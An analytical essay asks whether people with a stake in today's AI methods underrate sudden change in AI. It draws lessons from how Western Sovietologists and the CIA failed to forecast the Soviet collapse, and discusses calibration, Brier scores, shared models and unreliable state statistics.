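# Blind spots in forecasting sudden change in AI, and what the failure of Sovietology teaches about them

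## The question and the background it needs

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) come from people who build it, fund it or study it for a living. They know the subject best, and they often have something to lose if the field changes course. The claim is that people and institutions whose expertise, funding or identity rests on today's way of building AI give too little weight to the chance that another method will replace it, or that progress will abruptly stop or speed up.

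The main historical comparison is Sovietology, the Western academic and governmental study of the Soviet Union, mainly from 1945 to 1991. Most Sovietologists did not expect the Soviet state to collapse. *Anticipations of the Failure of Communism* (Lipset and Bence, 1994) quotes the political scientist Adam Przeworski, who called the fall of the East European regimes in 1989 "a dismal failure of political science".

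"Too little weight" here means less weight than the evidence available at the time supported. If forecasts were judged by what later happened, every expert who was surprised would be at fault. The claimed cause is the forecaster's stake, meaning what that person stands to lose or gain in career, money or reputation if the current approach gives way. If an AI researcher underrated a change for a reason unrelated to that stake, the forecast would still be bad, but the claim would be false of that researcher.

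### The Soviet collapse and the people who studied it

The events took less than seven years.

- **March 1985.** The Communist Party's Central Committee elects Mikhail Gorbachev general secretary, the most powerful post in the country.
- **1987.** Gorbachev widens *perestroika* ("restructuring"), his programme of economic and political reform.
- **March 1989.** Soviet voters choose between rival candidates for a new national congress.
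- **Autumn 1989.** Communist governments fall across Eastern Europe, and Moscow does not send troops to save them.
- **March 1990.** The party gives up its constitutional monopoly of power. Lithuania declares independence.
- **August 1991.** Hardliners attempt a coup against Gorbachev and fail within three days. Boris Yeltsin, president of the Russian republic, outlaws the party in the following months.
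- **December 1991.** The leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declare the union at an end. Gorbachev resigns on 25 December, and the Soviet parliament dissolves the state the next day.

The Sovietologists who watched this included university scholars, such as the British political scientist Archie Brown; government analysts, such as the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) economists who estimated Soviet output and army specialists like William Odom; and a smaller number of émigrés, such as the economist Igor Birman, who knew the Soviet system from inside. In October 1990, fourteen months before the Soviet Union dissolved, The Christian Science Monitor's *The Perils of Russia-Watching* already reported many post-mortems on the discipline. It quoted George Kennan, the diplomat and historian whom it called the dean of Sovietologists, as saying that in predicting Soviet events "there are only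 various species of ignoramuses."

Scholars disagree about how badly the specialists did. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018) examines whether economists and the CIA really failed to see the Soviet economy's decline.

### Three readings of a missed discontinuity

A discontinuity is a change much larger or faster than the preceding trend implied. There are three ways to explain why experts missed one. The stake reading is that they had good enough evidence, but their interests kept them from giving it enough weight. The method reading is that they were honest but used a poor procedure, such as trusting bad data or sharing a model that did not allow for the event. The limits reading is that no procedure available at the time could have predicted the event.

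Lipset and Bence discuss a version of each. They start with the limits, arguing that social science is inherently unable to predict particular events such as the fall of one regime. They borrow a distinction from the sociologist Daniel Bell between "crescive" changes, which build up gradually and with some momentum of their own, and "enacted" changes, which rulers decide on. A scholar who knew the Soviet Union's resources could reasonably guess that growth would slow, but could not work out from them what Gorbachev would do about it.

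The next possible explanation is bias, but Lipset and Bence's evidence counts against the simplest version, in which political sympathies produced the mistaken forecast. Soviet studies were highly political. The Right saw a tyranny too well armed and ruthless for anyone to overthrow from within, while much of the Left saw a distorted form of socialism that ultimately belonged to its own side. Yet both considered an internal breakdown close to impossible, so sympathy alone cannot explain the forecast. Scholars may also have had a stake in the Soviet Union's survival, whatever their politics. One could argue that those on the Left and Right had all built careers that depended on its continued existence, and Lipset and Bence's contrast between the two camps cannot settle that argument.

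Lipset and Bence themselves emphasise method. They argue that specialists neglected general trends of social change that sociologists readily recognise in other countries, or saw the trends and did not draw the obvious conclusion. They think a description of Soviet conditions in the 1980s should have left open the possibility of what then happened, though they do not blame anyone for failing to predict the acts of Gorbachev or Yeltsin. Most specialists ruled that possibility out, which Lipset and Bence remark was no less daring than predicting a revolution. By the same standard, it is reasonable to ask whether, and how far, an AI forecast allows for sudden change, without demanding a date.

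In principle, we can tell the readings apart by comparing how well different forecasters did. If having a stake caused the failure, forecasters without one should have done better on the same evidence. If the method caused it, outsiders who relied on the same data and models should have failed too, and people who looked at other data should have done better whatever their interests. If the limits reading is right, nobody did reliably better, and those who predicted the collapse were lucky or had been predicting it for decades. A single miss can have more than one cause. The first reading suggests finding other forecasters, the second suggests finding another procedure, and the third suggests preparing for several outcomes instead of relying on the forecast.

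### Paradigms and the current approach to AI

A paradigm is the set of methods, problems and standards of success that a research community shares and mostly does not question. The idea comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that in normal periods a paradigm supplies the puzzles that scientists work on. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn used the word in several senses and had the natural sciences in mind. Applying it to Soviet studies or to AI therefore stretches it somewhat.

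Scholars still use the term more broadly. Michael Cox, in *Why did we get the end of the Cold War wrong?*, applies it to realism, which was then the dominant theory of international relations and could not readily explain the events of 1989 to 1991.

Current AI starts from a neural network, a very large mathematical function made of layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. A training procedure feeds the network examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them, without anyone writing rules for the task.

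Training has two main stages. In the first, called pretraining, the network learns to predict an enormous body of text and other data, typically by guessing what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with more than 100 expert contributors. Developers track pretraining by the network's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. They use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past results, to predict how the loss will fall as the network, the data and the computation grow. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, describes pretraining as central to the field and says that other techniques mostly harness the intelligence it produces.

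The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, and the procedure rewards those that people prefer or that a computer can verify, such as a working program. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as honest assistants. Since 2024 developers have also had models use more computation when answering a question. A "reasoning" model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, which improves its performance on hard problems.

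Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, define the current paradigm in much the same way, and add that the weights stay frozen once training ends. Most of them work at Google DeepMind and so have a stake in AI. They report a fairly broad consensus that the current recipe will not reach human-level AI, so the claim about stakes cannot be that insiders think the recipe is complete. They separate evolutions of the paradigm, such as better memory or the ability to go on learning after release, from true paradigm shifts, such as a completely new architecture. Large research communities already work on the evolutions. They call the shifts nearly impossible to predict, which is the limits reading applied to AI, but add that this is no reason to dismiss the shifts.

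### Stall, replacement and acceleration

"Sudden change in AI" covers three things. One is a stall, in which an approach to AI stops yielding progress. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation that went back to the original predictions, dates AI's early optimism from 1956 to about 1973. After that, few experts discussed high-level machine intelligence as a medium-term possibility.

The replacement of one method by another is the case closest to what Kuhn described. Until the early 2010s, engineers working on image recognition hand-designed the visual features their programs looked for. In 2012 a neural network, AlexNet, won the field's main contest by a wide margin, and within a few years networks that learned their own features had displaced the older method.

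Whether a change counts as a replacement is a matter of degree. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander pictures AI methods as a family tree and asks how far back a successor would share an ancestor with today's language models. Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic, would replace language models but keep deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), while Gary Marcus, another, would combine deep learning with something else. A forecaster can give these two outcomes very different odds, so a probability of "a new paradigm" means little unless the forecaster says which kind of change it covers.

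The third kind, abrupt acceleration, needs no new method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trend lines to four measures of AI ability. On three of them, the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 brought a one-time jump, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, had no visible break.

Even after a sudden change, observers can disagree about what kind of change it was. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, proposes a more mundane explanation as the default, which is that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied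 two years of accumulated research at once. If so, loss began falling much faster while the underlying research continued at an ordinary pace.

The kinds can also occur together. Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ranging from a stall to an acceleration. The historical parallel for the acceleration is DNA sequencing, which sped up because of new methods. But in the acceleration scenario, AI progress continues "within existing paradigms", with algorithmic breakthroughs as well. None of the four scenarios includes another method replacing the current one. This is weak evidence of a blind spot, because the scenarios track what AI can do rather than how it works.

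A stake in AI can bias forecasts of different kinds of change in different directions. American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026), a critic's essay on large language models (LLMs), describes an industry "entirely focused" on very large general-purpose models that require trillions in investment. A company in that position has a strong incentive to play down the risk of a stall and play up the chance of acceleration, since the prospect of rapid gains helps it raise the money.

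Insiders have different stakes in replacement. A laboratory that owns chips and data centres might adopt a new method quickly; Alexander supposes that laboratories already have proposals they would try if scaling stopped working. A researcher whose skill lies in tuning today's models has more to lose. Critics have stakes too. Someone who champions a rival method gains from replacement, and someone who has staked their reputation on AI being a bubble gains from a stall. The claim that a stake makes people underrate sudden change is therefore most plausible for stalls and uncertain for replacement. For acceleration, a stake may have the opposite effect.

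### Calibration, and how little one event proves

The claim that forecasters give "too little weight" to something is a claim about their probabilities, and there are standard ways to check those. One is to measure calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the forecast events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in five of the events they give a 20% chance will happen.

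The Brier score measures accuracy more broadly. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the forecasts, where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who says 50% every time gets 0.25.

For example, Bengio and colleagues report a pilot study that asked how likely AI was to soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accuracy. Suppose each group gave its median answer for each of ten unrelated events, and two of them happened.

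| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Average over the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.160 |
| 8% | 0.846 | 0.006 | 0.174 |

The 20% forecasts score slightly better. If only one of the ten events had happened, the 8% forecasts would have scored better, with 0.090 against 0.100. The study asked only one question, so whichever group gave the actual outcome a higher probability would score better, and we would learn little about its calibration.

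The same applies to 1991. Suppose a Sovietologist in 1985 gave a 5% chance that the Soviet Union would dissolve by the end of 1991. That forecast scores 0.90, which looks very bad. But one in twenty of the events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster puts at 5% does happen, and this may have been one of them. The event still carries some information, since a rival who had said 30% gave six times as much probability to what occurred and deserves credit in that proportion. But calibration can only be judged over many forecasts.

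The large number of specialists who missed the collapse adds little evidence, because they read the same journals and used the same statistics. A thousand of them being wrong together is closer to one miss than to a thousand. Selection is also a problem. People study 1991 because it came as a surprise, but no one studies the specialists who correctly expected Communist rule in China and Cuba to survive those years.

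A single case refutes a forecaster only if they put the chance at zero. The "near impossibility" that Lipset and Bence attribute to both Left and Right comes close to that, but it can't be given a Brier score because it isn't a numerical probability.

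## What Soviet specialists forecast, and what they missed

By 1987 Western specialists could see that Gorbachev was serious about reform, and they argued over how much he could change. Almost none of them thought he might bring the whole system down. Lipset and Bence treat Archie Brown as typical of the hopeful specialists and William Odom as typical of the sceptics.

Brown complained that the sceptics counted nothing short of a full market economy as real reform, a standard he considered unrealistic. He hoped for changes such as elections with a choice of candidates, weaker ministries and much larger concessions to the market. Party and state institutions would still have a role in running the economy, though a different one. Voters did get a choice of candidates in March 1989, but by the end of 1991 the party that was supposed to manage the reforms had lost power.

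Odom wrote that if Gorbachev was after fundamental change, the chances that he could control it were "small, virtually nil". He therefore inferred that Gorbachev only wanted to restore the old system's vitality. Odom was right about the risk, since Gorbachev did lose control of what he started, but wrong to assume that a leader would not start something he could not control.

Jerry Hough, an American political scientist, tabulated the ages and postings of Soviet officials, and by 1980 he had identified Gorbachev as one of a few younger leaders likely to bring great changes. Other specialists replied that the party had moulded the young officials in the same way as the old ones. Hough turned out to be right about Gorbachev, but he was wrong to expect the Soviet system to survive. In a 1979 textbook, he had written that any future evolution was "highly likely to retain the framework of the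 present system".

Even when the crisis was obvious, some specialists thought commentators were exaggerating it. In March 1989, Abele sent the same questions to Odom and to Alexander Dallin, a historian at Stanford. Dallin's answer, quoted in *Looking Back at Sovietology* (Abele, 1990), was that "the threat was exaggerated and the collapse has been exaggerated." The answer was published in October 1990, though it is undated and may come from before the revolutions of autumn 1989. But Dallin also said that the Soviet system's survival was not a foregone conclusion, and that the system had turned out far more fragile than he and most of his colleagues had imagined.

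### The people who forecast a collapse

A minority did expect the Soviet Union to break down. The table gives some of the best-known forecasts, including one that failed outright.

| Forecaster | Written | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michel Garder, French officer | 1965 | The regime collapses | By 1970 |
| Andrei Amalrik, Soviet dissident | About 1969 | War with China, then the end of the empire | By 1985 |
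| Bernard Levin, British journalist | 1977 | New leaders end the system peacefully | No date, though he "supposed" 14 July 1989 |
| Daniel Patrick Moynihan, US senator | 1980 | The Soviet empire may break up | During the 1980s |
| Randall Collins, American sociologist | 1980 | Extensive decline, with the loss of the outer republics | Very likely before 2000 |
| Zbigniew Brzezinski, political scientist | 1989 | Long turmoil, with a breakup as one of five possible outcomes | Turmoil "for the next several years" |

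Amalrik usually gets the most credit. In 1994, the reviewer for The New York Review of Books thought Amalrik might have come closest. Amalrik argued that the regime was relaxing its control because it was decrepit. Educated professionals wanted the rule of law, and workers and collective farmers resented their lot. He expected violent anger if living standards stopped rising. The non-Russian nationalities would pull away, and any serious shock could then bring down the regime.

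Much of that fits what happened, but Amalrik expected it to follow from a war with China, and there was no such war. *An Apocalyptic View of Russia's Future*, a Time report written when his essay was new, describes the sequence he predicted. China attacks once it has enough nuclear weapons, some time between 1975 and 1980. The war drags on, Moscow pulls its troops out of Europe to fight it, and Eastern Europe breaks away. Riots follow in Russian cities, until a lost battle or a disturbance in Moscow topples the government. Reeve, in *New Notes from Underground*, a review of the book, gives 1985 as the latest date for the collapse. Lipset and Bence leave China out of their summary of Amalrik, which makes him look more accurate than he was.

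Collins argued from the general behaviour of empires. He thought the Soviet Union had taken on more economic, military and political commitments than it could sustain, and that even its privileged classes no longer believed in its ideology. He expected the central power to break down and lose the Baltic, Ukraine, the Caucasus and Central Asia. This forecast was largely accurate, though academic journals had been reluctant to print the article. But it covered any time up to the end of the century, which made it easier to get right. Sanderson (1995), in a mailing-list reply headed *re: collapse*, granted that Collins had called it correctly but suspected luck, because he doubted that overextension was the real cause. One correct forecast cannot settle whether Collins was right about the cause, since a bad theory can also produce one.

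Other forecasters started from population statistics. In the 1970s the American demographer Murray Feshbach compiled Soviet figures showing that infant mortality was rising and adults were dying younger, a combination that Lipset and Bence say appeared in no other country. Moynihan pointed to the death rates, the slowing economy and tension between nationalities when he said in 1979 that the Soviet system "could blow up". In January 1980 he told the Senate that the decade's defining event might be the breakup of the Soviet empire. The Soviet Union lost control of Eastern Europe in 1989 and broke up in 1991. Moynihan was premature, though, when he announced in October 1984 that the Soviet Union "has collapsed". Emmanuel Todd, a French scholar trained in historical demography, also relied on infant mortality. In a 1976 book he predicted that badly executed reforms would lead the non-Russian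 republics to secede, which is close to what happened.

The French historian Hélène Carrère d'Encausse has been much praised for seeing early that the Soviet Union was unstable because it contained so many nations. A reviewer for The New York Review of Books points out that this praise tends to omit her reasoning. She thought the rising birth rate in Central Asia was the ethnic factor most likely to bring the union down. The breakup came from other republics instead. Lithuania declared independence early in 1990, and the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus later ended the union.

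Levin came closest to predicting how Soviet rule would end. He imagined officials who did their duty and followed the party line faithfully, but who had privately admitted the truth about their country. One day enough of them would reach the top to recognise one another, and change would come without barricades or a general strike. He based this on Czechoslovakia and other East European countries, where dissent had already appeared inside the elite. The article later became famous for its date, 14 July 1989, the bicentenary of the storming of the Bastille, because the East European governments fell a few months after it. But Levin had said in the same passage that guessing the date was neither possible nor useful, and he offered that one "for neatness' sake".

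Robert Conquest, a British historian, wrote in 1969 that the Soviet political system was dangerously unsuited to its society and economy, and that change "may be sudden and catastrophic", but he gave no date. His essay appeared in *Dilemmas of Change in Soviet Politics*, a collection that Brzezinski edited. Six of its fourteen contributors considered collapse a serious possibility, though not an immediate one.

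Brzezinski raised the possibility for twenty years but never firmly predicted it. In 1970 he listed "political disintegration" among the consequences if the party could not loosen its controls enough for a modern economy. In 1976 he thought social change would take several generations to show in Soviet politics. His 1989 book *The Grand Failure*, which Dallin had in mind when he complained of exaggeration, predicted that perestroika would fail. But Brzezinski still considered a breakup less likely than renewed stagnation, and he gave some form of communism slightly better than even odds of surviving in the Soviet Union until 2017.

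These forecasts look less impressive beside the ones that failed. In 1941 the US War Department told President Roosevelt that Germany would conquer the Soviet Union within three months. When a group of scholars discussed Garder's book in 1967, the Yale professor Frederick Barghoorn called it the latest in a long line of apocalyptic predictions, and the regime outlasted Garder's deadline by two decades. An analyst who wrote every January from 1923 that the Soviet state would last the year would have been right 68 times and wrong once, so specialists had good reason to be wary of predictions of collapse. So many people made such predictions, on grounds as different as war with China and Central Asian birth rates, that one of them was likely to come close to the right year by chance.

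The reasons that several forecasters shared are better evidence of insight than the dates they predicted. Amalrik, Collins, Moynihan, Todd and Carrère d'Encausse all pointed to the nationalities. Collins, Moynihan and Levin all thought that people inside the system had stopped believing in it. These writers had different politics and methods, so their agreement is harder to attribute to luck.

### What economists and the CIA knew about the economy

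Moynihan later became the CIA's most prominent critic and wanted to abolish the agency. He accused it of overestimating the size and growth of the Soviet economy for forty years. He said its analysts "kept reporting that the economy was soaring!" and thought the economy was about three times as large as it turned out to be.

The charge about growth is wrong for most of the period. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* traces what economists inside and outside the CIA wrote at the time. In the late 1950s they were alarmed, and Allen Dulles, then the CIA's director, warned that Soviet industry was growing by 8 or 9% a year and could dangerously narrow the gap with America by 1970. But in January 1964 the agency reported that the whole economy's growth had fallen from 6-10% in the 1950s to less than 2.5% in 1962 and 1963. Bad harvests explained much of the fall, and growth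 then partly recovered.

In 1966 Rush Greenslade, the CIA's leading expert on the subject, called the Soviet economic slowdown "a well-known story". The *New York Times* had been running headlines about it for two years. Those headlines alone disprove the later claim by Igor Birman, the émigré economist, that people began to talk about problems in the Soviet economy only in 1981 or 1982.

The decline continued, and the agencies kept recording it. The National Interest's *The CIA Vindicated* quotes the growth rates the agencies gave the White House in 1985. Average growth had fallen from 5.3% a year in the late 1960s to 3.7% in the early 1970s and 2.6% in the late 1970s. In Leonid Brezhnev's last years in power, from 1979 to 1982, it was 1.6%.

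The size of the Soviet economy is harder to establish. In 1970 the CIA estimated that Soviet output had risen from about 48% of American output in 1961 to 51% in 1969. In 1984 it estimated that the ratio had fallen from 58% in 1975 to 55%. The two sets of estimates can't be combined into one series, because the later one also revised the figure for 1970 upwards. But neither shows the Soviet economy quickly catching up with America's.

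If the CIA's 55% was three times too high, the Soviet economy was only about 18% the size of the American one. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance* argues that an economy that small could not have built the Soviet armed forces. The CIA's *Gorbachev's Economic Programs* (1988) put the defence sector at 15 to 17% of Soviet output in the mid-1980s. If the economy was only a third as large as the CIA estimated, the same forces would have taken 45 to 51% of output, which is hard to believe in peacetime.

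The CIA may still have made a smaller error. Lipset and Bence call the high estimates untenable, given what Soviet officials and scholars disclosed under Gorbachev. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance* concedes that they were probably too high. But it also quotes Angus Maddison, an authority on national accounts, who in 1998 still considered the CIA's growth figures the most reasonable available.

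In any case, neither the level nor the trend amounts to a forecast of collapse. Plenty of poor countries have stable governments, and 2% annual growth doesn't obviously threaten the state. The economists can fairly say that they saw the decline, but to find out whether anyone drew the political conclusion, we have to look at what the intelligence agencies told their government.

### The intelligence estimates from 1985 to 1991

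The main documents are National Intelligence Estimates, in which the American intelligence agencies give the president a joint judgment. Berkowitz (2008), who began his career at the CIA, argues in *U.S. Intelligence Estimates of the Soviet Collapse* that the estimates served the president well. He says analysts had three tasks: to detect the long decline five to ten years ahead, then to identify the trends that could turn it into a crisis, and in the last year to recognize that the crisis was approaching. He thinks they managed all three. The passages he quotes support his claim about the first task and largely support the one about the third, but they give much less support to the one about the second.

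In their 1985 estimate, the agencies described serious and worsening troubles in the Soviet Union, but judged that over the next five years, "and for the foreseeable future", these would neither challenge the Kremlin's political control nor threaten the economy with collapse. Berkowitz defends this judgment by arguing that such estimates normally looked only five years ahead, and the end came just after that. The National Interest makes the same point. But in this estimate the agencies looked further ahead, both in referring to "the foreseeable future" and in expecting the regime to be grappling with its problems through the rest of the 1980s "and well beyond".

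In December 1988 the agencies were gloomier. They expected no substantial improvement in the economy over the next five years, and wrote that nobody could confidently predict the outcome of the process Gorbachev had begun. Their main findings still described a modest worst case, in which strikes, falling output and unrest among the nationalities might strengthen the conservatives and force the leadership into "a major retreat". The estimate was about economic policy, however, so it was not an obvious place to discuss the end of the state.

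Berkowitz says that by spring 1989 the agencies were telling American leaders that the situation was essentially irretrievable. The passage he quotes is milder. It says that "in the extreme" Gorbachev's policies and political power could be undermined and the stability of the Soviet system fundamentally threatened, and that the elite's anxiety might lead to a coup or an assassination. This does treat a breakdown as possible, which the 1985 estimate did not.

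The next estimate fits his account less well. The website Alpha History reproduces the opening of *The Soviet System in Crisis*, which the agencies issued in November 1989 to cover the following two years. They expected the crisis to continue beyond that period whatever the regime did, and they expected domestic problems to occupy the regime "for years to come". They wrote that Gorbachev's position in the leadership appeared "relatively secure". The Soviet state dissolved 25 months after the estimate. The agencies had understood that the crisis was deep, but in these opening judgments they assumed that the regime would still exist to deal with it.

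The late warnings were much better. In April 1991 the CIA's Office of Soviet Analysis warned in a memo, "The Soviet Cauldron", that the economy was in a downward spiral and that explosive events were increasingly possible. One possibility was a coup by reactionary leaders who thought it was their last chance, which they attempted four months later. On 17 August, the day before the plotters moved, President Bush's daily briefing warned that hardliners might act. Bush later stressed that he had received no specific information on what would happen or when, but Robert Gates, who handed him the briefing, remembered it as a clear warning.

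The defence warrants some caution, partly because the CIA helped choose the evidence. Fischer, who worked on the agency's history staff, published 24 declassified assessments from the period in *At Cold War's End* (1999). According to the foreword, he tried to pick the most important analysis, and there is no sign that he hid the embarrassing parts. A complete archive would still be a better basis for judging how often the agencies warned and how often they reassured.

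### Judging the record without hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event more foreseeable after it has happened than it was before. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA from 1977 to 1981, gave an example in 1991 when he asked why so many people had been insensitive to "the inevitable". He said he had never heard of a systemic economic problem while in office, although in July 1977 the agency reported "serious strains" ahead.

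The collapse may not have been inevitable. Berkowitz thinks a more ruthless leader could have held the state together for another ten or fifteen years. Boris Yeltsin, who had little reason to flatter his rival, wrote in a memoir that Gorbachev could have carried on like Brezhnev and that the people's patience would have outlasted him. If they are right, a forecaster in 1985 who gave a low probability to a collapse by 1991 may not have been mistaken.

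Hindsight also makes forecasters who seem to have been right look better than they were. Readers remember Levin's date but forget the war with China that Amalrik predicted, and a sentence that begins "in the extreme" looks like a firm warning once the extreme has happened. To allow for this, we need a standard that does not depend on how things turned out, and Sovietologists had two before the collapse.

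The first is Daniel Bell's distinction between gradual changes and rulers' decisions, which he applied to Soviet studies in 1958. Bell compared a gradual process to drifting ice, which an analyst can follow and, to some degree, predict when it will break up. An analyst forecasting a decision has to rely on practical judgment, and accident or stubbornness may prove the forecast wrong. By this standard, specialists should be judged on how well they forecast the slow processes and forgiven for missing the decisions.

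Soviet specialists' assessments of economic growth were adequate. So was the work of the social historian Moshe Lewin, who described in 1988 how an educated urban society had outgrown a state built to rule peasants. The record on health is mixed, because Feshbach published the figures but, according to Odom, most analysts ignored such trends.

The specialists' clearest failure was underestimating national feeling among the Soviet peoples. Lipset and Bence recall that scholars, Marxist or not, had long expected industry, cities and schooling to dissolve ethnic loyalties everywhere. Dallin admitted that his colleagues had concentrated on the leaders in Moscow and knew "frightfully little" about what people thought in the rest of the country. National feeling had been growing for years, so Bell's distinction does not excuse the specialists for missing it. It does more to excuse Odom, who understood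 that the system could not survive fundamental reform and misjudged only what Gorbachev would choose to do.

Dallin himself proposed the second standard, that what happens should at least fall within the range of what an analyst considers possible. He thought it unfair to test scholars on single events. American scholars had not predicted the civil rights movement in their own country, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did not foresee his own removal in 1964, despite having good intelligence.

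The 1985 estimate fails this test, as do the 1987 forecasts by Brown and Odom. Hough allowed a little room for error by writing "highly likely". Richard Pipes, a historian at Harvard, passes. In 1984 he saw the makings of a revolutionary situation, and he left open whether the Soviet elite would give up some of its power or risk losing everything by trying to keep all of it.

Dallin's test is too easy to pass. The economist Milton Friedman and his wife Rose, who were not Soviet specialists, passed it in 1980 with one sentence saying that the collapse of communism seemed unlikely but that they did not rule it out. Brzezinski's list of five outcomes also passes, with a breakup near the bottom. Forecasters should also say how likely each outcome is, and almost none of those discussed here gave a figure.

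Odom suggested a third approach, judging specialists by how well they understood the system's logic and the limits it set on its leaders. By that standard, he thought they had "not done badly". His verdict seems generous, because many of them had believed that this logic ruled out dismantling the system.

Most of the field failed Dallin's test, even though it is an easy one, and that judgment is not just hindsight. In 1969, when the Soviet economy was still growing by about 5% a year and Feshbach had not yet published his figures, six of the fourteen writers in Brzezinski's collection took collapse seriously. Brzezinski chose the contributors, so they may not represent the field at the time. But they show that a careful writer could treat collapse as a real possibility on much weaker evidence than specialists had in 1987, when almost all of them left it out.

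## How shared models and supplied data narrow what a field expects

Specialists left collapse out of their forecasts, perhaps partly because they shared a model, a simplified account of how the Soviet system worked. Nobody can study a country or a technology without one. But researchers use their model to decide what to measure, and the measurements tend to confirm it because they cover the things it describes best. Few people collect evidence about anything else, so forecasters never assign a probability to an outcome that the model leaves out.

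That omission does lasting harm because evidence cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Suppose an analyst gives collapse a 1% chance, then learns something ten times more likely if a collapse is coming than if it is not. The chance rises to about 9%, and a second, independent finding of the same strength raises it to about 50%. An analyst who started at zero stays there and has to explain both findings some other way. Without written numbers, neither the Sovietologists nor their readers could tell whether the Sovietologists meant 1% or zero.

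Academic habits made such numbers rarer. *Getting it right, getting it wrong* (Kennedy-Pipe, 1999) reviewed a collection of essays on the failure of Soviet studies. The collection's editor, Michael Cox, argued that academics disliked futurology and preferred to study the world as it was. He thought the most important factor was the assumption, which specialists hardly ever challenged, that the Soviet Union would survive.

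### Two models of the Soviet Union

The totalitarian model dominated Western scholarship on the Soviet Union from the 1950s to the 1970s. Its best-known versions came from the philosopher Hannah Arendt and from Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski, who also applied it to Nazi Germany. As Lipset and Bence summarise it, a totalitarian regime places every organisation, even purely social ones, in a single hierarchy under a dictator, and governs through terror, mass propaganda and surveillance. Because its ideology aims to remake human nature, it reaches much further into private life than an ordinary dictatorship.

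On these premises, change from within looked impossible, because opponents need an organisation of their own and the regime had absorbed or destroyed every one. Researchers who accepted the model so studied the party, the police and the propaganda. Stephen Cohen, a leading critic of the model, complained that they saw only a party-state imposing its will on an inert society. Lipset and Bence think his complaint goes too far. Friedrich and Brzezinski had allowed for "islands of separateness" such as the family and the churches, and at a conference in 1953 the political scientist Karl Deutsch was already discussing "cracks in the monolith".

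Evidence did eventually weaken the model. Joseph Stalin died in 1953, no comparable dictator replaced him, and repression became milder and more predictable. In the 1960s, academic exchanges let American graduate students spend long periods in the Soviet Union. The historian Abbott Gleason recalled that two years there usually destroyed any sympathy for the Soviet system but also undermined belief in the totalitarian model, because the students saw that friendship and private life flourished. The Vietnam War had also made many younger scholars suspicious of anything that sounded like Cold War propaganda.

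They turned to a pluralist model, in which the Soviet state balanced competing interests and could therefore adapt. Peter Rutland, a contributor to Cox's collection, found that many specialists expected gradual change to let the system manage economic decline and political dissent, which made radical change seem unnecessary. Jerry Hough's forecast that the Soviet framework would last belongs to this school. Some years after Merle Fainsod's death, Hough revised Fainsod's standard textbook. Fainsod had been one of the six contributors to Brzezinski's 1969 collection who took collapse seriously.

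The two models differed on almost everything, but both led scholars away from expecting collapse. Lipset and Bence trace this to the question scholars were asking, which was how the system worked. Anyone who asks that assumes that it does work, and so looks for whatever stabilises it. The question was sensible, since a list of weaknesses cannot explain how a state lasted seventy years. But it gave scholars little reason to study the conditions under which the state might fail.

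The totalitarian model was still the less misleading of the two. Brzezinski drew on it when he warned that the system might disintegrate, and Lipset and Bence call it the most fruitful of the paradigms for anticipating major change. Someone who thinks a system is rigid can at least imagine it breaking, whereas someone who thinks it is adaptable can interpret each crisis as the start of another adjustment.

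A shared model explains only part of the failure, though. Robert Daniels, another contributor, pointed out that Sovietology was never one discipline. Its historians, geographers and anthropologists mostly didn't claim to predict anything, so the charge fits the political scientists best. Stephen White added that by the late 1980s the profession agreed that Soviet socialism was in deep crisis, although few thought communist rule would collapse. These specialists had noticed the evidence of decline, but their models limited the conclusions they drew from it.

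### Figures that the state supplied

Western scholars could not audit a Soviet factory or freely survey its workers. Vladimir Shlapentokh, a sociologist who emigrated from the Soviet Union, argued in Cox's collection that American specialists favoured methods that relied on what they could observe and count. In a closed country, what they counted was almost certain to be of doubtful value.

The Soviet government had an obvious reason to publish flattering figures, and distortion began before the figures reached it. Managers earned bonuses for meeting the plan, which encouraged them to report that they had met it. In 1987 the journalist Vasily Selyunin and the economist Grigory Khanin attacked the official statistics in the Moscow journal *Novy Mir*. They calculated that national income had grown six- or sevenfold between 1928 and 1985, compared with about ninetyfold in the official statistics.

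Western economists knew that the official growth rates were unreliable, so they rebuilt the totals from physical quantities, such as tonnes of steel, and applied their own price weights. This removed much of the exaggeration, but the quantities still came largely from Soviet publications, and a tonne of poor steel could count for as much as a tonne of good steel. Lipset and Bence blame reliance on Soviet data for the widespread belief that the economy was doing well, and for the high estimates of its size that the CIA shared.

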